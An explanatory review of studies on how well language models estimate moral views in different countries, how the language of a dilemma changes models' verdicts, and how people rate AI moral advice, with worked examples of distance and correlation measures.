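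## How closely models' moral estimates match people in different countries

A researcher can compare a model's answers with survey responses from each country instead of writing one answer key for everybody. A model that badly misestimates what Moroccans care about is likely to misjudge how a Moroccan user's family will react to its advice.

Researchers test models in three ways. Some ask the model to predict, for example, how the average Jordanian would rate divorce. Others tell it to answer as if it were Jordanian. Others ask it whether divorce is justifiable, without mentioning Jordan, and compare its answer with Jordanian opinion. Unlike a wrong prediction, which is a factual error, a verdict that few Jordanians share may not be a mistake, because a majority can be wrong. The disagreement still matters to a Jordanian who wants advice.

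### Predicting moral concerns in 48 countries

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) summarise a large test of how well AI models predict people's moral views in different countries, which they published in full in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They used a survey in which 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements about the six moral foundations from 1 to 5, and reweighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, they then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

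The models overestimated people's overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations, and they underestimated equality and purity in most nations, especially less Westernised ones. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the study, highlights care as the value that models most overestimated and purity as one they underestimated. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail said that models misrepresent less WEIRD nations by "portraying them as less morally concerned than they actually are".

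The researchers checked whether using English had caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models' estimates for non-Western countries were still too low. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with a questionnaire based on Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

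Neither check rules out the possibility that people in some countries agree more readily with any statement that sounds virtuous, as the Ghanaian trainee teachers perhaps did. If Nigerians do this, their survey averages overstate their moral concern, and a model's correct estimate of that concern would look too low. The replication and the second questionnaire would have the same problem if they also relied on people rating virtuous-sounding statements. But a general habit of agreeing cannot explain why the models' errors differed between values, with estimates too high for care and too low for purity.

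### Why a perfect correlation can hide a large error

Zewail and colleagues measured how far a model's estimates for a country lay from the survey with the Euclidean distance,

d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²],

where each m is the model's estimate for one of the six foundations and each h is the human average. A distance of 0 means that all six estimates are exactly right. The table shows an invented country and two invented models.

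| | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Equality | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Proportionality | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Loyalty | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Authority | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Purity | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Distance from survey | | 0.93 | 2.45 |
| Correlation with survey | | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Model A's squared errors are 0.04, 0.16, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.64. They add up to 0.86, so its distance is √0.86, or 0.93. About three quarters of that sum comes from purity. Model B rates every foundation one point too low, so its distance is √6, or 2.45.

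A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Model B puts the foundations in the right order with the right gaps between them, so it correlates perfectly with the survey. But it would understate people's strong moral concerns, as the GPT models did for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Distance doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, because a model that was one point too high on every foundation would also score 2.45. Researchers who report distances therefore need to report the direction of the errors too.

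The choice of measure also affects which real model does better. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to predict average survey answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated better with the survey answers (0.60 against 0.50), but Llama's were closer to them, with a mean squared error of 0.34 against 0.43. The survey data came out after both models' training ended, so neither could have memorised them.

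### How EvalMORAAL reaches correlations near 0.90

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports much higher correlations. It tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, against the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 countries whether 19 acts, including divorce, bribery and terrorism, are ever justifiable. It also used a 2013 Pew Research Center survey that covered eight topics in 39 countries. For each country and topic, the model had to recall the local norms, reason about whether the act was acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable). On the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.903 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.890 for GPT-4o and 0.886 for Gemini Pro. An earlier study using the same survey found only 0.35 to 0.41 for GPT-3.

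GPT-4o did well in this study and badly in the one by Zewail and colleagues. The two studies asked different questions, and a model may correctly predict that Moroccans disapprove of casual sex but not how strongly they endorse a statement about purity. The measure also affects the result. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated a single correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. Some of the variation comes from differences between topics rather than countries, because people nearly everywhere reject terrorism more firmly than divorce.

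If differences between topics accounted for, say, 70% of the variation in the survey, a model that always gave the worldwide average for each topic would achieve a correlation of √0.70, or about 0.84. A correlation pooled across topics and countries can therefore be high even if the model's estimates barely reflect how countries differ. Calculating the correlation across countries separately for each topic would be a better test of whether the estimates capture those differences.

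The three best models made sizeable errors, averaging from 0.17 for drinking alcohol to 0.41 for political violence. The range from −1 to +1 corresponds to the World Values Survey's scale of 1 to 10, so an error of 0.41 is nearly two points on the survey's scale. Some of that error may have arisen because the researchers counted missing answers as 0, the midpoint, which makes a country where many people decline to answer look more tolerant of violence than it is.

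Across all 20 models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Mohammadi and colleagues found the weakest results in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Zewail and colleagues found their largest distances in two of the same regions, the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, although the studies used different questionnaires and measures. The size of the gap in correlations is harder to interpret because, where people condemn nearly every act on the list, their ratings vary little from topic to topic, and errors of the same size then lower the correlation more.

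Other studies found a less clear divide between Western and non-Western countries. In the survey of family values, GPT-4.1's predictions were among the most accurate for the United States and Italy, but among the least accurate for Denmark, France and Japan. Llama's predictions were most accurate for India, South Africa, the United States, Switzerland and Italy. *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, found a bias towards WEIRD populations, but also that models represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

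### Predicting, role-playing and answering for oneself

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models the same 101 World Values Survey questions in several ways. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in 2026. The study covered Canada, using the French-language interviews, and 12 other countries, with prompts written in the language of the interviews. The table gives the average distance between a model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is closer.

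| Model | No country mentioned | User says where they are from | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Three of the models came closest to local opinion when asked to predict it, but Claude's results were nearly the same for all three prompts that named a country. GPT-5.4 evidently had more information about local opinion than it used when a user only mentioned a country. That may be the right behaviour for an adviser, since someone who says "I am from Egypt" has not asked what most Egyptians think.

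These distances cannot fall to 0 unless everyone in a country agrees, because the researchers compare the model's single answer with the whole spread of human answers. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that says yes is 0.30 away, and no other single answer is closer. The table is therefore more useful for comparing ways of asking than for judging how much the models could improve. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, partly because it often declined to answer in Arabic.

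The models improved most on religion when they predicted respondents' answers. GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced the order of countries from least to most religious, but it did not predict the high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they were less optimistic. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models predict large, well-known differences between countries better than subtler ones.

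Role-play is even harder when the model has to imitate individuals. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 real survey participants in each country, and asked it to answer as each one. Its answers correlated at only 0.28 with theirs. It came closest in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Its results for India and South Africa were among the worst, although its predictions of the average in those countries had been among the best. Part of this reversal may be because individuals are harder to imitate in a country where they differ more from one another. Even so, accurate predictions of a country's average are little evidence that a model can imitate individuals there.

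### What models say when nobody names a country

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini for its own verdict on 13 acts from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, using the languages of each country's survey interviews. They then calculated the distance between every pair of countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's. The distance was the square root of the average squared difference between the two countries' answers.

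Suppose people in two countries differ by five points on divorce and one point on bribery. The distance between the countries is √((25 + 1)/2), or about 3.6. If the model's answers in the two countries' languages differ by only one point on each act, the distance shrinks to 1. Similarly, WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly.

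Most of the convergence came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers in every language clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper describes these answers as stricter than local opinion in other countries, which is inconsistent with its observation that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these acts. Answers in the WEIRD range should usually be more permissive than opinion elsewhere. On bribery, tax cheating and similar acts, the model rated nearly everything as wrong in nearly every language, more harshly than most populations do. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

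The method produces some of this convergence. The prompts did not specify a country, so countries with the same language received the same answers. Because 86% of Kenyan interviews were in English, Kenya's score came mostly from the English answers, which alone would move it closer to Britain's. A shared language cannot explain convergence for countries such as Bangladesh and Indonesia, because no Western country in the data uses their languages.

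A model may also hold information that does not appear in its verdicts. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent different countries internally with how similar those countries are in the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, so models tend to have similar representations of countries with similar values, though the relationship is only moderate.

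### Western and Chinese models

If the people who build a model determine its values, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than Western models do. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models consistently put individualistic values such as "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as "Harmony".

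*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using the moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey's questions about justifiable acts. All 20 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting the models in Chinese and telling them to answer as a Chinese person reduced the difference only slightly.

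The two findings are compatible, because a Chinese model could value harmony more than an American model does and still be closer to the average American than to the average Chinese person. In Haslett and colleagues' data, the largest difference was in care, which Americans and the models rated above the other foundations but Chinese participants did not. Like the Americans, the models also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

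Haslett and colleagues standardised each person's and each model's ratings before comparing them, so their measure works like a correlation and ignores whether a model's ratings are too high or too low overall. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese people. Some of the models' resemblance to Americans may therefore reflect how widely the Chinese participants differed from one another. But all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

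### Whose opinions the surveys record

Zewail and colleagues collected their main sample online. People in Nigeria or Morocco who fill in online questionnaires are probably better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than most people there, and reweighting by age and sex does not correct for that. If they also hold more Western views, the models' estimates may be further from the average Nigerian's views than the study suggests. For particular values, the estimates could instead be closer.

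Some surveys have better samples but cover fewer countries. The survey of family values that Dillion and colleagues used requires a random sample of at least 1,000 adults per country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Neither survey includes an Arab country, and the only sub-Saharan country in either is South Africa, so the best data barely cover the regions where models seem to do worst.

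Two surveys can also disagree about the same countries. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted questions from the World Values Survey by moral foundation and compared the results with the moral foundations questionnaire in 15 countries. The two surveys' country rankings agreed closely on purity, loyalty and authority, but were only weakly or even inversely related on the other foundations. The disagreement may partly reflect the sorting, which was done by three language models, or a lack of good questions about care in the World Values Survey. The finding that models underestimate purity is easier to trust than the finding that they overestimate care, because the human evidence on purity is more consistent. Questionnaires may not allow such comparisons between countries at all, since *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* cites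 a failure of measurement invariance between Iran and the United States for the older version of the moral foundations questionnaire.

An accurate national average can also describe very few people's views. If half of a country rates divorce at 1 and the other half at 9, a model that predicts 5 gets a perfect score for matching the average, though nobody chose 5. *Mind the Gap*, a study of public opinion in Asia, found that popular models matched people's views on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. When Dillion and colleagues asked models how many Americans would choose each answer, or how widely the answers would spread, most models reproduced the range of opinion better than when the researchers asked them the same question hundreds of times. However, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B did poorly when asked for proportions.

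### Where the errors may come from

Models are trained on more text from some societies than others. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine older open models answer as members of different groups in 59 countries. The results were better for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. Qi and colleagues also found that wealth was the strongest of the WEIRD dimensions. Wealth, technology and press freedom tend to go together, and countries that have them publish more online, so these correlations cannot show which one matters.

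For most models in Jian's study, accuracy also varied only modestly between countries, with a standard deviation of 3% to 5% of the average. It varied most for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models, so size alone did not make accuracy similar across countries.

Human feedback could add a second bias. Companies train models to be harmless, and Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is part of care, the foundation on which models and Americans most differ from Chinese participants. The same training might explain why GPT models overestimate care when they predict other people's answers. Chinese companies may also have trained models partly on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. This could pass on American values without any Chinese developer choosing them. Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast they found to both pretraining and human feedback.

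The evidence for these explanations is mostly indirect, because companies rarely publish their training data. Jian and colleagues tested them more directly by comparing models before and after further training. Training Llama 2 further on text in a particular language improved its accuracy for speakers of that language, though unevenly, which supports the idea that gaps in the text matter. Training on preferences did not systematically improve accuracy or equality between countries. But the preferences came from an existing general-purpose collection, so the result does not show what would happen if Moroccans or Nigerians supplied the ratings.

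Building a model for a particular region has not solved the problem by itself. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a model made for Arabic. When asked to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, Jais gave answers that were further from local opinion than those it gave in English with no country named. All four general models moved closer to local opinion on the same test. The version of Jais tested had only 8 billion parameters, so its small size may explain the result better than its training in Arabic does.

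## How the language of a dilemma changes a model's moral judgement

People who ask a model for advice seldom name their country, but they usually write in their own language, and the language alone can change its moral judgement. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English but sided with them when given a Chinese translation.

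The model may have adapted to Chinese family norms, its verdicts may be unstable, or it may understand Chinese less well than English. These explanations have very different implications for a user in Chengdu.

Researchers usually test whether language changes a model's moral judgement by translating an English benchmark. This takes little work and lets them compare answers to the same question, but the translated situation may make little sense locally. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) mentions American stories set at Thanksgiving or at the burger chain Wendy's, which keep those settings when translated directly into Korean or Hindi. A reader in Delhi could follow such a story but might well judge it by American customs, so the answer would reveal little about Indian ones.

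A model that receives a dilemma translated into Chinese often reasons in Chinese too. If its verdict changes, the cause could be how it read the dilemma or how it reasoned about it.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the Moral Machine's dilemmas about a driverless car into a test called MultiTP. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Each dilemma appeared with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 items. Because models tend to avoid such choices, the researchers wrote the start of each answer, up to the words "it should save", and let the model finish it.

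For each language, the study calculated how often a model spared women, the young, the fit, people of high status, the larger group, and humans rather than pets. For example, a model that spared the young in 80% of the relevant dilemmas in German and 50% in Chinese would have age scores of 0.8 and 0.5. The study then compared each language's scores with the preferences of Moral Machine visitors from countries where people speak that language.

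The 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama. Very few matched human preferences well overall, and the match varied between languages. However, models did about as well in languages with little online text as in major ones.

That is surprising, but the dilemmas are unusually easy to read. The English set uses only 61 different words and the Swahili set only 70, so a model can follow them with very little Swahili. The human data are also weak for smaller languages. The Moral Machine website offered only ten languages, and Swahili was not among them, so the people who represent Swahili speakers answered in another language.

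Differences between languages should also be compared with differences between versions of the same model, because a result for one language may not hold for the next version. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on similar dilemmas. On a scale from −1 (always save the passengers) to 1 (always save the pedestrians), one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.7 and a later version 0.7, while people scored 0.1. Larger open models were closer to human preferences, but updates did not reliably bring a model closer.

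### Lower scores in Hindi and Urdu

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used longer and more varied cases. They translated the ETHICS benchmark and MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 stories about breaking rules, into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. They tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and instructed them to reason in the language of the question.

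Most models had their highest F1 scores in English and their lowest in Hindi or Urdu. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model handles both the acceptable and the unacceptable cases well. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, Mistral 7B scored 0.77 in English, 0.67 in Spanish, 0.46 in Hindi and 0.35 in Urdu.

These scores measure agreement with the original English-language labels. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which verdicts are correct without answers from speakers of these languages.

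Some of the results nevertheless look like failures to understand or use the language. In the virtue part, the model has to decide whether a character shows a named trait, and Mistral's score fell from 0.88 in English to 0.22 in Urdu. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so a South Asian view of virtue is an unlikely explanation. OLMo 2, the largest of the seven models, gave usable answers to only 14% of the Chinese items in MoralExceptQA, so its Chinese score of 0.17 is based on about 21 cases.

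Farid and colleagues also had another model label the ethical theories in the explanations. Explanations in Hindi and Urdu relied more on duty and divine command, while those in English and Spanish relied more on utilitarianism and the social contract. The researchers see a parallel with survey findings about collectivist and Western societies. However, another of their analyses linked purity more strongly to the models' verdicts in English than in Hindi or Urdu. They had expected the reverse, and attributed the result to the training data. If matches are explained by culture and mismatches by faulty data, no result could count against the cultural interpretation.

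### Separating the story from the reasoning

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the story's language from that of the reasoning language by testing mixed combinations, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. They used 847 quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, which they rewrote in the same first-person form. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged every story in all four combinations. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese.

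The table shows the design and the results for Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each figure is the percentage of Reddit posters the model judged to be in the wrong.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one and find a drop of 24 points. The other two cells show that this drop comes mainly from the reasoning language. Changing the reasoning language shifts the result by an average of (|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) / 2, or about 24 points. Changing the story's language shifts it by less than 3 points, calculated in the same way down the columns.

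Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the verdicts more lenient. Ernie was an extreme case, while neither effect reached 3 points for Claude.

The label "reasoning language" is too simple, though, because some models did not reason in the language they were told to use. When Ernie was given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese and told to reason in English, it still reasoned in Chinese every time. Yet it judged 43.6% of the posters to be in the wrong, compared with 31.5% when it was told to reason in Chinese. The difference probably came from the instruction to be a native English speaker. Among the six models that nearly always reasoned in the language requested, the two effects were closer,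 at 5.2 and 3.5 points.

In a small trial with 30 stories, Li and colleagues also told three models to answer in Chinese without changing their moral standards. This prevented only 12% to 33% of the changed verdicts, so role-play does not seem to explain all of the changes. The models' reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long, in characters, as their reasoning in English. Chinese needs fewer characters, but the models may also have deliberated less.

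The averages also don't show many of the changes in individual verdicts. Suppose that translating 100 stories turns ten verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten others the opposite way. The share of harsh verdicts stays the same, but 20 people get different advice. On the Reddit stories, changing only the story's language altered about 18% of verdicts, as did changing only the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language altered 16% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language altered 13%. These figures matter more than the averages to someone who asks about one quarrel.

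The models' explanations sometimes show what changed between languages. In one Reddit story, a couple who have lost their apartment to their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister, who objects when they shower together. In English, the verdict was against the sister, for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it was in her favour, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", although nothing in the story suggests that the family is Chinese.

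In another case, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The verdict in English was that this is censorship, while the verdict in Chinese was that it is acceptable, on the grounds that social media management in China stresses "a clean cyberspace". That reason describes official policy, which is not evidence of what Chinese users think is right.

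### Adapting the story as well as the words

Lee and colleagues tried to fix the problem of foreign settings with MCLASH, a benchmark that adapts an English collection of 345 long, high-stakes situations into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. In one situation, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down some trees, and their chief assumes they may all take the wood home. An ethics commission reprimands him. The model then reads about a person who values strict conduct in public service but also thinks it crucial to forgive honest mistakes, and must judge whether that person would find punishing the chief acceptable. The correct answer is "ambiguous", because the person holds both values.

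The model Qwen3-32B first adapted the situations by replacing names, institutions and customs with local ones. Native speakers then corrected the results against a checklist, and the researchers dropped situations that did not fit. Next, the model adapted the descriptions of people, and the researchers translated the finished stories back into English to look for leftovers such as American company names. The benchmark has 1,852 situations, including the English originals, with five descriptions for each.

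The result is more natural than a direct translation, but these are not dilemmas that Koreans wrote about Korean life. The researchers told Qwen to preserve the values at stake, so a story set in a Korean company may still contain an American conflict. The answer key comes from the described person's values, not from Korean opinion. This avoids the problems of majority voting, but it means MCLASH tests whether a model can follow someone's stated values in Korean. A model could do this perfectly without being able to predict how Koreans would judge such cases.

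Lee and colleagues also developed a method, MET, to improve the answers. They wrote a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, such as deontology, care ethics and analysing who is affected, and translated it into each language. The model first selects the grounds that seem most relevant, then reasons with them in the user's language. The researchers enforce the choice of language by starting the reasoning with a word such as the Spanish "Primero".

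Models often selected ten grounds but used only a few, so the researchers added a training stage and called the result MET-D. They generated 500 new scenarios per language, had the model answer questions about them, and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| Language | Original model, free to reason in any language | Original model, made to reason in the user's language | MET | MET-D |
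|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Spanish | 65.7 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| Malay | 62.5 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| Chinese | 55.9 | 57.7 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| Korean | 56.7 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 57.9 |
| Hindi | 52.3 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Average | 60.7 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |

The original model scored almost seven points lower when it reasoned in Hindi. Since the correct answers depend on values that the text spells out, the drop is good evidence that the model's Hindi is weak, not that it has a different moral outlook in Hindi. Even after training, the model did worse when reasoning in Hindi than the original did when it could use another language. Reasoning in the user's language still lets the user read and check it, a benefit the scores don't measure.

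The theories helped less than the training did. MET alone did not change this model's average, and it lowered Gemma3-4B's by almost four points. The trained Qwen model scored 61.4 without grounds in its prompt and 62.8 with them.

### A theory for each language?

Lee and colleagues next measured how much each ground improved the scores in each language. English scores improved most with weighing rival moral theories by their probability and with reasoning from first principles, which the researchers connect to Enlightenment rationalism. Spanish scores improved most with authority based on relationships, which they connect to Latin American family values. Korean and Chinese scores improved with contractarianism, which they connect to Confucian ethics.

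The last connection is hard to defend. Contractarianism justifies a rule by what people would agree to under fair conditions, but a Confucian son's duties to his mother do not depend on his agreement. The researchers describe Confucian obligations as mutual contracts, which interprets them through a theory that goes back to Thomas Hobbes. The list of 37 grounds does not include role ethics or any Confucian, African or Islamic theory, so the model could not have selected one.

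The explanations also came after the results. If Korean had gained most from care ethics, that would have been just as easy to call Confucian. The 37 grounds and six languages make 222 possible pairings, some of which would show large gains by chance. The scores measure how well a small model follows described characters, so they aren't evidence of what Korean speakers believe.

A more direct test in the study counts against the cultural interpretation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on one language at a time and tested it on all six. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of training in one language on another depended on how similar the languages were, not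 the cultures.

MET has the model choose grounds for each situation, so it does not fix a theory for each language. The danger is that developers might turn the pattern into a rule. Farid and colleagues recommend building "culturally grounded ethical theories" into training, and warn that a workplace chatbot might neglect religious duties that South Asian users expect it to consider. Their concern is reasonable, but a system that assumed every Urdu speaker reasons from divine command would misjudge a secular lawyer in Karachi.

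### The moral of the story

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked for the lesson of a story instead of a verdict. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant that refuses to feed the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have food should share it. They took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, 588 morals in all. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same, and were instructed to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned.

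A program then scored how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were typically closer to a person's moral than two people's morals were to each other, even when both people used the same language. But nearly all the models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening, but differences between individuals may explain more of it. Two people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant. Most of the variation among people was therefore between individuals. A model that always gives a typical answer will look uniform next to individual people, even if it correctly reflects the small differences between cultures.

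Readers did not seem to mind the uniformity. In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, they consistently preferred the ones GPT-4o wrote to the ones people wrote. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred one by someone who shared their country and language. Popularity with local readers is therefore poor evidence that a model reflects local views.

### People change their answers too

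Bilingual people also judge differently in different languages. In 2014, the psychologist Albert Costa and his colleagues reported that more people would push the man off the bridge in the Footbridge dilemma when they read it in a foreign language. Their answers to Switch hardly changed. Li and colleagues cite later studies of this "foreign-language effect", which often makes people's choices more utilitarian. One explanation is that a foreign language arouses weaker feelings, including horror at pushing someone.

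The effect depends on which language is foreign to the reader, not on the culture associated with it. A Spaniard who reads the dilemma in English and an American who reads it in Spanish tend to shift the same way. If models showed a similar effect, with English as their native language, they would become more utilitarian in Hindi, Chinese and Spanish alike. The explanations in Farid and colleagues' study do not fit this prediction, because those in Hindi and Urdu relied more on duty. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would.

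People's moral judgements also shift between languages, but that does not justify the models' behaviour. A Spaniard who reads a dilemma in English does not adopt English values by doing so, and may well want to reconsider the answer at home.

### Telling the explanations apart

If a model's verdict changes with the language, something about the language mattered, but that could just be the model's weak grasp of it. To check, researchers can ask questions whose answers should be the same in every language, such as who did what in the story or what a described character would want. If a model fails these in Urdu, its moral verdicts in Urdu are not evidence of any moral outlook. By this standard, many of the low scores in Hindi and Urdu probably reflect poor comprehension, at least in the small models that researchers tested.

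If the model understands the story, researchers need to know how often its verdict changes within one language. They can reword the English version, change the order of the options and ask again. Suppose 18% of verdicts change between English and Chinese, but 15% change between two English wordings. Most of the apparent effect of language would then be ordinary inconsistency.

A stable difference between languages is not enough to show that a model adapts to culture. People who speak the language also have to judge the same cases. The model's verdicts should move towards theirs, and stay the same where speakers of both languages agree. The Chinese dilemmas in Li and colleagues' study came with Chinese annotations, which put half of the posters in the wrong. Nearly all the models blamed fewer than half in English, and most blamed even fewer in Chinese. Adaptation to those annotators would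 normally bring the rate closer to half, although an overall rate can hide better agreement on individual cases.

Researchers can also vary the setting and the language separately. They could write about a family in Chengdu in English and a family in Ohio in Chinese, then check which of the two the verdict depends on. Language doesn't reliably show where someone lives, since many Chinese speakers live in Singapore or Vancouver and Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries. An adviser that had adapted to culture would use what it knew about the people involved, and would not apply Chinese bathing customs to an American family because someone had translated their story into Chinese.

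## How people in different countries judge and follow AI moral advice

Moral advice from an AI has little effect, good or bad, unless people follow it. Researchers therefore study how people receive the advice as well as how sound it is, and they measure at least three things.

The man who finds that his elder brother has been paying his rent with their mother's savings may think a model's answer is well argued, which is a judgement of its quality. He may or may not trust the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. Reliance is one form of uptake, which covers any shift towards the advice, even if only the man's opinion of what he should do changes. He could admire the answer and distrust the model, but still tell his mother because the answer recommended it.

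### Blind ratings of quality

The best-known claims that AI has moral expertise depend on ratings by people who did not know who wrote each text. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, the 286 American adults in the final sample compared ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers picked the best passages from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer every time. Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not more compassionate. For intelligence, the median participant favoured GPT-4's passage over the student's in three more pairs than the reverse.

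Using undergraduates makes this a weak test of expertise. Also, half of the acts broke social conventions rather than moral rules. These acts included eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office. Eating with one's fingers is normal in much of India, and a tailored skirt is ordinary office dress for men in Fiji, so readers there might find both sets of explanations odd.

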